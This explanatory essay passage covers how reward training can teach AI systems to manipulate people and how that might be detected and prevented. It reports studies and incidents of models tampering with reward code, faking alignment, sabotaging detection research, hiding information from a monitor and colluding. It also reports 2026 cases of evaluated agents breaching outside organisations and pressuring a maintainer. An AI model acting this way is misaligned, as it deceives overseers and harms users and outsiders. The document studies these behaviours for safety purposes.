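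Developers could give overseers an AI helper that points out mistakes and attempts at manipulation. Ward, Everitt and colleagues show with causal diagrams that the learner may still have an incentive to deceive the person, and may gain one to deceive the helper too. Even so, the helper may make deception much harder. Ward and colleagues also worry that the two systems might collude. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen expects collusion if the helper also seeks reward, because a more advanced agent could offer to secure maximum reward for both of them. His argument assumes that the helper also meets assumptions 1 to 4, since the offer would otherwise have no obvious appeal to it.

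### Losing control through bad measures

Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) describes a slower failure that doesn't require a single agent to take over. Trial and error is good at improving whatever people can measure quickly. It is easier to train a system to persuade people than to help them find out what is true, and easier to train it to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. As AI systems take over more of the work in companies and government, they get better at improving such measures by any available means.

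At first the measures mostly rise because things are improving. Later, a police force might score better by suppressing complaints and making people feel safer than they are, and a company might score better by misleading its customers and regulators, much as a trading agent can gain by distorting a benchmark. People can notice these problems and choose better measures, but Christiano worries that their corrections will increasingly rely on information the system has learned to shape, until they can no longer understand or change what is happening.

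Turner's objection has less force here, because a reporting system that has learned to hide bad news contributes to the failure whether or not its goal is reward. Christiano's argument assumes that measures diverge from success faster than institutions can repair them. Institutions already employ auditors and inspectors because people game measures too, and a company whose product fails eventually loses customers. These corrections work best when people can see the harm and trace its cause, and less well when the harm is slow or widely spread, such as a gradual decline in how accurately officials understand the country they govern. How fast AI would widen the gap between measures and success is an empirical question, which the essay addresses with a scenario rather than measurements.

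### Does small-scale gaming spread?

These arguments would be easier to judge if researchers knew whether a model that learns to game its training in minor ways goes on to do so in worse ways. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and co-authors, mostly at Anthropic, trained a language model on a series of environments that it could game in increasingly serious ways. In the first, the model could agree with users' political views, and in a later one it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. In the final test, which wasn't part of its training, the model had access to the code that calculated its reward.

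After training in a series of environments that it could game, a model rewrote the code that computed its reward in fewer than 0.2% of about 33,000 trials. A model without that training never did so in 100,000 trials. When the researchers trained the model to stop gaming the early environments, tampering became rarer but didn't disappear. Gaming can therefore spread from flattery to tampering, though in this experiment it did so very rarely and after training in environments designed to encourage gaming.

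Monte MacDiarmid and co-authors at Anthropic used more realistic training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told a pretrained model how to cheat on programming tasks, through extra training documents or its prompt. They then trained it by RL on coding environments that Anthropic had used for its own models and knew to be exploitable. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that the training hadn't rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When they asked it to help with code for research on reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials, in ways that would have made cheating harder to detect.

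That sabotage is close to manipulating an overseer, because people who relied on the weakened detector would wrongly conclude that a model was behaving well. Standard safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversations, but the model still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have missed that misbehavior.

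The researchers found that when the training prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable, the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. Rewarding the same kind of act in the same way had very different effects depending on how the prompt described the act. This fits better with Turner's view that reward shapes a model's tendencies than with the view that a model rewarded for cheating simply learns to want reward. The spread from cheating to wider misbehaviour is still just as serious, since a model that comes to treat itself as a cheat may behave badly where no reward is available.

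Both studies made gaming easier to learn, the first through its series of environments and the second by telling the model about the cheats. We therefore can't infer from their rates how often ordinary training would have these effects. Williams and colleagues found a narrower kind of spread with simulated users, in which a model trained only to give advice also lied about bookings.

### Agents that acted on outsiders

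In the summer of 2026, several reports described agents that affected outsiders during tests. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Anadolu Agency reported in July that, according to Anthropic, the company's own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. An agent in another test reportedly pressured an open-source maintainer who had refused it.

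METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. An agent that reasons about the source of its reward, as Cohen describes, would have reason to study the scorer, but so would one that had merely learned to treat scores as a guide to what its task required. Neither METR's conclusion nor the fact that Anthropic's models breached other organisations shows that reward training produced the agents' apparent motive. To establish that connection, researchers would have to run the same test on a model before and after RL, or compare models trained with easily gamed rewards to models trained with rewards that are hard to game.

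Most of this activity targeted computers. The pressure on the maintainer is closer to manipulation because it was directed at a person's decision, but one case isn't enough to tell whether RL reinforced this strategy or the model was imitating the many arguments between programmers in its training text.

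## How can learned manipulation be detected and prevented?

Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning can reveal manipulation that it learned in training, but only if the tests include the situations where the manipulation occurs and measure the relevant behaviour. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% of users whose profiles described them as gullible, but its scores on standard sycophancy tests didn't get worse.

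### Finding behaviour that affects few users

Suppose a chatbot treats 98% of users well and gives harmful advice to the other 2%. In a test with a realistic mix of users, the share of harmful replies rises from zero to 2%, which a developer might attribute to noise or accept because other scores improved. If the test leaves out the user profiles, the share may stay at zero.

Reading individual conversations helps if the developer reads enough of them. If the chatbot targets 2% of users, a reviewer needs to read about 149 randomly chosen conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one with a targeted user. If it targets one user in 5,000, the reviewer needs to read about 15,000.

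It is probably best to sample replies from the training distribution (the kinds of conversation the model was trained on). Any clue the model uses to pick out exploitable users must have been present in those conversations, so if fresh replies are sampled in the same situations, the situations that prompt them will contain the clue even if nobody knows what it is. The reviewer still has to recognise a harmful reply. Williams and colleagues ran an automatic filter on the training conversations, and it missed the booking assistant that talked users out of booking.

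Another method is to give the model pairs of users who differ in one trait, such as the independent and gullible versions of Mateo. This can expose targeting that looks harmless in any single conversation. But the developer has to vary the right trait, which could be as arbitrary as a favourite colour. Testing 20 traits one at a time takes 20 pairs for each situation, and testing every combination of two takes another 190. A difference between the replies also doesn't prove manipulation, because a good therapist would speak differently to a dependent client too, so someone has to judge whether each reply serves the user who receives it.

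### Counting tactics or measuring outcomes

Automatic tests usually look for manipulative tactics in a model's messages. Shen and colleagues checked whether such tests predict how much people's beliefs change. Their participants chose an everyday question, such as whether to spend more time on their career, and rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking to GPT-4o. The researchers then applied four existing methods of detecting manipulation or persuasion to the conversations. None of the methods' scores correlated with the size of the belief change.

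Asking language models to predict the belief change directly worked better. The correlation was about 0.3 to 0.5, so the predictions accounted for roughly 9% to 25% of the variation. Some models consistently overestimated the change and others underestimated it. For now, such predictions might help a developer choose which conversations to investigate, but they can't replace measurements on people.

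The Google DeepMind experiments mentioned in the first section measured both tactics and outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three conditions:

- In the control condition, people read information cards that favoured one side.
- In the second condition, people talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns. The model had a covert goal, such as moving the person towards a risky investment fund, and instructions not to deceive or invent misinformation.
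- In the third condition, the model had a covert goal and instructions to use specific manipulative cues.

The cues included appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. In the public policy conversations, a language model judge found at least one cue in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal, and in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to use the cues.

The next table shows the percentage of people who changed sides, counting only those who initially opposed the side that the cards or the model favoured. The percentages come from the study's counts and odds ratios.

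| Condition | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information cards | 31% | 35% | 46% |
| AI with a covert goal | 46% | 62% | 41% |
| AI also told to use manipulative cues | 49% | 65% | 55% |

In public policy and finance, both versions of the AI changed more minds than the cards did. Telling the model to use manipulative cues significantly affected this measure only in health. Similarly, in an experiment by Sabour and co-authors, which Shen and colleagues describe, a hidden goal alone was nearly as effective as explicit psychological tactics.

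Some cues may even backfire. People were less likely to change their beliefs when a conversation contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely when it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and they weren't corrected for multiple comparisons.

Effects on behaviour were smaller. In finance, 60% to 62% of people who had talked to the AI staked some of a real bonus on their chosen investment, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards. In public policy, the AI made more people willing to sign a petition but had no significant effect on donations. In health, it had no significant effect on either behaviour the researchers measured. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on nearly every measure, so a test in one country may not predict effects in another.

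The control condition makes the results hard to interpret. People in the AI conditions had a conversation, while people in the control condition read a few cards, so the gap could reflect the benefit of being able to ask questions. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the large effect in finance. They call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because it includes honest persuasion. A group that talked to an AI with no covert goal would have helped separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of conversation.

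To study what a model learns from reward, a developer could remove the covert goal and compare the model before and after RL. Simulated participants would be cheaper than human ones but might distort the result. When Akbulut and colleagues generated synthetic conversations, the rate of manipulative cues more than doubled, to 22.3% for the model given only a goal and 64.5% for the one instructed to manipulate.

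### A threshold for dangerous manipulation

The company uses some of these results in its safety rules. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels", abilities that could allow severe harm without added safeguards. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a level for harmful manipulation. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), this level covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes contexts. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still described the level as exploratory.

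Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists harmful manipulation under misuse, alongside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and covers misalignment in a separate section. The manipulation threshold therefore concerns what a model could do for someone who wants to manipulate people. A chatbot that had learned to encourage a few gamblers could fall well below that threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis that dates this version to 17 April 2026, criticises the framework for relying on the company's internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

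Akbulut and colleagues note that other developers, including Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, have begun to mention harmful manipulation or related ideas in their public documents. Because developers define and test it differently, their models would be hard to compare from such documents alone.

### Ignoring reward that comes through the person

Developers might prevent manipulation, rather than only detect it, by training systems on a better objective. In Everitt and Hutter's causal diagrams, a system can gain by influencing someone only if a path runs from its action through the person to its reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose training the system as if that path didn't exist.

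They divide the world into ordinary state, which the system may use freely, and "delicate" state. State is delicate if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Someone's political beliefs are an example. Let Z be the delicate state and ā a default action, such as doing nothing. Up to a constant, the path-specific objective scores an action a by

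E[U(a, Z_ā)]

where U is total reward and Z_ā is how the delicate state would have developed after the default action. The system gets credit for everything else its action achieves, but the calculation leaves out any reward that it gained by changing the person.

In the example of the recommender that could convert Bob, keeping his outlook fixed at its original value in the calculation changes the score for showing him conspiracy content three times from 100 to −300. The recommender therefore does better by leaving him alone.

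A path-specific objective removes an agent's reason to change the delicate state, but it doesn't make the agent protect it. Farquhar and colleagues show this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long path, because its score assumes the person will still be in the way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short path.

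To use the objective, a developer must estimate how the person would have changed by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default policy, using a simple rule for how people tend to change, or assuming that people don't change. They tried all three on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. They treated users' interests as delicate, but not users' loyalty to the site, reasoning that a recommender may fairly earn loyalty through good service.

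All three versions slowed the change in users' interests but did not stop it. They did not meaningfully reduce recommendation accuracy, and they added less than 15% to training time. In this simulation, people grow more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their interests. Accurate recommendations changed them faster because they kept showing the same topics.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate state to be stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They think political preferences might be fairly stable, since people already encounter influences from many directions. But they also consider a user who happens to be radicalised by the content they find most interesting. A recommender could radicalise this user just by serving their existing tastes, with no incentive to change those tastes. Proving that a state is stable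 remains an open problem.

Experiments also generally can't identify these effects over more than one step. A company can observe what a user did after seeing a video, but not what the same user would have done later if the video had affected everything except their tastes. To estimate that, the company needs a simulation or extra assumptions, and the reward will be wrong if its model of users is wrong.

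The objective may also remove incentives that a chatbot should have. If a chatbot tutor's reward comes from pupils' answers and the developer treats pupils' beliefs as delicate, the tutor gets no credit for teaching them anything. The developer would have to separate the beliefs that the tutor should change from those it shouldn't, which brings back the problem of defining manipulation.

### Penalising changes in preferences

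A penalty deals with the side effects that path-specific objectives ignore. The developer predicts how a policy will change people's preferences, compares the result with a baseline, and trains the system to maximise

reward − λ × (distance from the baseline)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The system loses points for changing people whether or not it gains anything from the change.

In Carroll, Dragan and colleagues' simulated recommender, described earlier, a penalty of this kind cut engagement by about 30%, to slightly below that of a myopic recommender. That loss would matter to a company that sells advertising, although part of the lost engagement had come from moving users towards tastes that most of them didn't start with.

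Setting λ is difficult. Suppose the recommender loses λ points for each step that Bob begins as a conspiracy theorist. Without this penalty, converting him increases total reward once training counts three steps. With λ at 50, it does so once training counts four, so a penalty that seems large has almost no effect. With λ at 90, converting him never increases total reward, because he then yields only 10 points a step, the same as before his conversion, and the recommender can't recover its initial loss. A developer could choose 90 only by knowing in advance how much reward the conversion would bring.

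A penalty strong enough to protect Bob would also discourage a recommender from introducing someone to jazz. The baseline can allow for ordinary changes in taste, but the penalty treats good and bad departures from the baseline alike unless the developer specifies which are good.

### Approving each step in advance

Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific method changes which effects count towards reward, whereas MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") changes when the reward arrives. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed MONA to stop systems from learning harmful multi-step strategies, including ones that overseers wouldn't recognise as harmful.

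Ordinary RL reinforces an action partly because of the rewards that come after it. MONA trains the system to maximise only

r_I + r_A

for the current step. Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The system can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer expects to be useful. The overseer must give this approval without seeing what the action actually led to.

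In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program, which earned reward for passing those tests. The model was also rewarded for writing correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well. If the task is to recognise prime numbers, for example, a model could test only primes, and a program that always answers "yes" would pass.

Invented numbers show why ordinary RL and MONA can learn different things from the same rewards:

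| Tests the model writes | Reward for the tests, including approval | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Too simple | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Ordinary RL favours the simple tests because their total reward is higher. MONA trains the test-writing step using only the first column of rewards, so it favours the thorough tests.

With ordinary RL, Gemini 1.5 Flash learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, and its programs earned high rewards but did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. With MONA, it earned lower measured rewards but wrote much better programs. This pattern held over ten runs of each method.

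The researchers also tested MONA in a loan-application task and a simple grid world. In the first, ordinary RL taught a model to evade a monitor by passing on an applicant's nationality in a hidden form. In the second, an agent could block a camera that its reward depended on. MONA avoided the multi-step cheating in both. The experiments used environments built to make such cheating possible, and the two experiments with language models had only two steps. They therefore show that the mechanism works, but not how it would perform in long conversations with people.

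MONA doesn't help with manipulation that succeeds in a single step. The researchers say it can't stop a chatbot from choosing a flattering reply over a truthful one. Their causal analysis also shows that the system still has an incentive to make the overseer think an action will turn out well, although it gains nothing from preparing for rewards at later steps.

The selfish trustee in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment won investors' trust and then betrayed it. Under MONA, its early generosity would earn only what the overseer thought it was worth, so the later profit from betrayal wouldn't teach it to build trust. But keeping the money in the last round would still bring an immediate reward, and only the overseer's disapproval of that step could outweigh it.

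The protection weakens if overseers adjust their approval after seeing results. The researchers found that multi-step cheating could then return. Such adjustments seem hard to avoid in a commercial product, because a company wants its overseers to learn which kinds of reply keep customers. Population-based training similarly weakened the myopia of Krueger and colleagues' learners.

MONA also prevents a system from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The researchers give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think the risks are still limited, but they expect it to matter more when systems can find strategies that experts can't evaluate.

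### Changing what raters see and whose ratings count

Preventing single-step manipulation requires better feedback. If the person rating the booking assistant could see the failed search, a false confirmation would earn a low rating. Giving the rater the full log, more time or later information about the outcome can remove some of the reward for misleading them. In Chandna and colleagues' corrected reading experiment, accuracy rose during training when both the model and the reward model were given the story.

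Giving raters better information takes time and money, and a log of thousands of lines is useful only if the rater can follow it. Waiting for outcomes also slows training and may not be possible if the harm appears years later. Lang and colleagues' results, described earlier, show that correcting for what raters can't see may fail even when the developer knows exactly what the raters believe.

Giving raters more information also does little about changed preferences, since Bob's ratings are already honest once he has been converted. Better-informed raters therefore mainly protect against deception about facts, while path-specific objectives and penalties address changes in what people want. A chatbot that flatters someone and gradually makes them dependent might require both kinds of protection.

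A more direct remedy is to keep users' ratings out of the reward. A particular user's reaction then doesn't affect training, so the model can't learn to pick out the users who reward bad advice. Meta's live experiment gives some support, since the chatbot trained without hearts said fewer needless goodbyes. The drawback is that the developer loses an easy source of information about what users need, including complaints about real failures.

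Using paid annotators instead of users doesn't remove every incentive to manipulate, because annotators can also prefer agreement or miss errors. User feedback can also influence the model through A/B tests, as it did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. A company that repeatedly trains several models and releases the most popular one is selecting for approval, even if no rating enters the reward. It may be safer to use thumbs-down ratings to find conversations for informed reviewers to examine, and to train only on the reviewers' verdicts.

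### What each objective gives up

The remedies described so far don't specify which changes in a person are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that define acceptable change in different ways. The table lists all eight, including the three that already appeared in Bob's and Derek's stories.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Can favour making people easier to please |
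| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Ignores the objections of earlier selves |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Can lock in old preferences, and can still change people |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up improvements on that course, and can still change people |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with a rule against changing their natural development | Often permits only inaction |
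| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Can favour clickbait and prevents planning |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Requires a contestable choice, and can still move people away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version of themselves that the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

Several of the remedies resemble entries in this table. Path-specific objectives are close to natural shifts reward if the developer simulates a default policy, and to initial reward if the developer assumes that people stay as they are. Both versions therefore share a weakness with those entries. Derek would keep wanting to be a poet if left alone, so either version would still push him into a life that he will dislike. A very strong penalty on preference change works much like the constraint in the fifth row, which would stop a tutor from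 teaching anything that changed how a pupil judged the lessons.

The last objective tries to allow good influence without requiring a designer to decide which version of a person is right. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if every version of the person would judge it at least as good as having no system at all. For a policy π and the policy of doing nothing, π_noop, the condition is

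EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

where EU_θ is the expected total reward when the version of the person with cognitive state θ scores every step. ParetoUD then picks a policy from those that pass, such that no other passing policy would be better for one version and at least as good for the rest.

Suppose the recommender could also show Bob cooking videos, which leave his outlook alone. Over three steps, the two versions of Bob would score three of its policies as follows, with invented numbers for the cooking videos:

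| Policy | Original Bob | Converted Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30 | −300 |
| Show cooking videos | 45 | −150 |
| Show conspiracy content | −300 | 300 |

Cooking videos are unambiguously desirable because both versions of Bob prefer them to nothing. Conspiracy content does not meet this test because it would leave the original Bob much worse off by his own standards.

Without the cooking videos, as in Carroll and colleagues' original example, doing nothing is the only policy that passes. Original Bob loses 110 points for each step in which the recommender shows conspiracy content, so he vetoes every policy that ever shows it. Since Diana's numbers are identical, the standard also rules out every nudge to exercise.

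The standard gives a veto to every version of the person the system could bring about, including versions that could exist only through manipulation. A more capable system could probably bring about more versions, so it might have fewer permissible actions than a weaker system, even if it never used its extra influence. Defenders could reply that a system with that much power over people should be more cautious.

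Critics can also question whether doing nothing deserves its special status. A transplant patient who is considering skipping a dose may be harmed if a chatbot stays silent, yet a version of the patient who resents all medical advice could veto a warning. Carroll and colleagues accept that the standard may be too restrictive. They suggest that if no action is unambiguously good in a setting, developers should consider whether to build the system at all. They are also cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem. On that view, developers should look for a defensible compromise for each product, and one that is reasonable for a medical chatbot might be far too intrusive for a news feed.

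### What EU law prohibits

Legislators have had to make such a compromise too. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, with the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

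The words "or the effect" matter for manipulation that a system discovers in training, because they mean that a company need not have aimed to distort anyone's behaviour. A recital in the Act adds that it need not have intended the harm either. The word "purposefully" makes it less clear whether the Act covers learned manipulation. If a chatbot learned from gamblers' ratings to flatter them, the company could argue that nobody chose the technique on purpose. A regulator could answer that the training process selected flattery because it worked on the gamblers, and that exempting learned manipulation would defeat the point of including effects.

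The harm requirement probably excludes many of the behaviours described in earlier sections. A companion app that keeps someone talking for another minute and a half is unlikely to cause significant harm in a single conversation, although repeated pressure on a vulnerable user might. A therapy chatbot that encourages a recovering addict to take methamphetamine meets the requirement much more clearly. Akbulut and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

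Testing before release is limited because researchers can't ethically cause participants significant harm in order to measure it. Akbulut and colleagues used small stakes for this reason. They also argue for examining manipulative behaviour directly, since a developer can observe it before anyone is harmed. After release, the best evidence would be in the company's records. A regulator with access to those records and to earlier versions of the model could check whether training had made the chatbot treat vulnerable users differently, and what happened to those users afterwards, without having to prove what anyone at the company intended.
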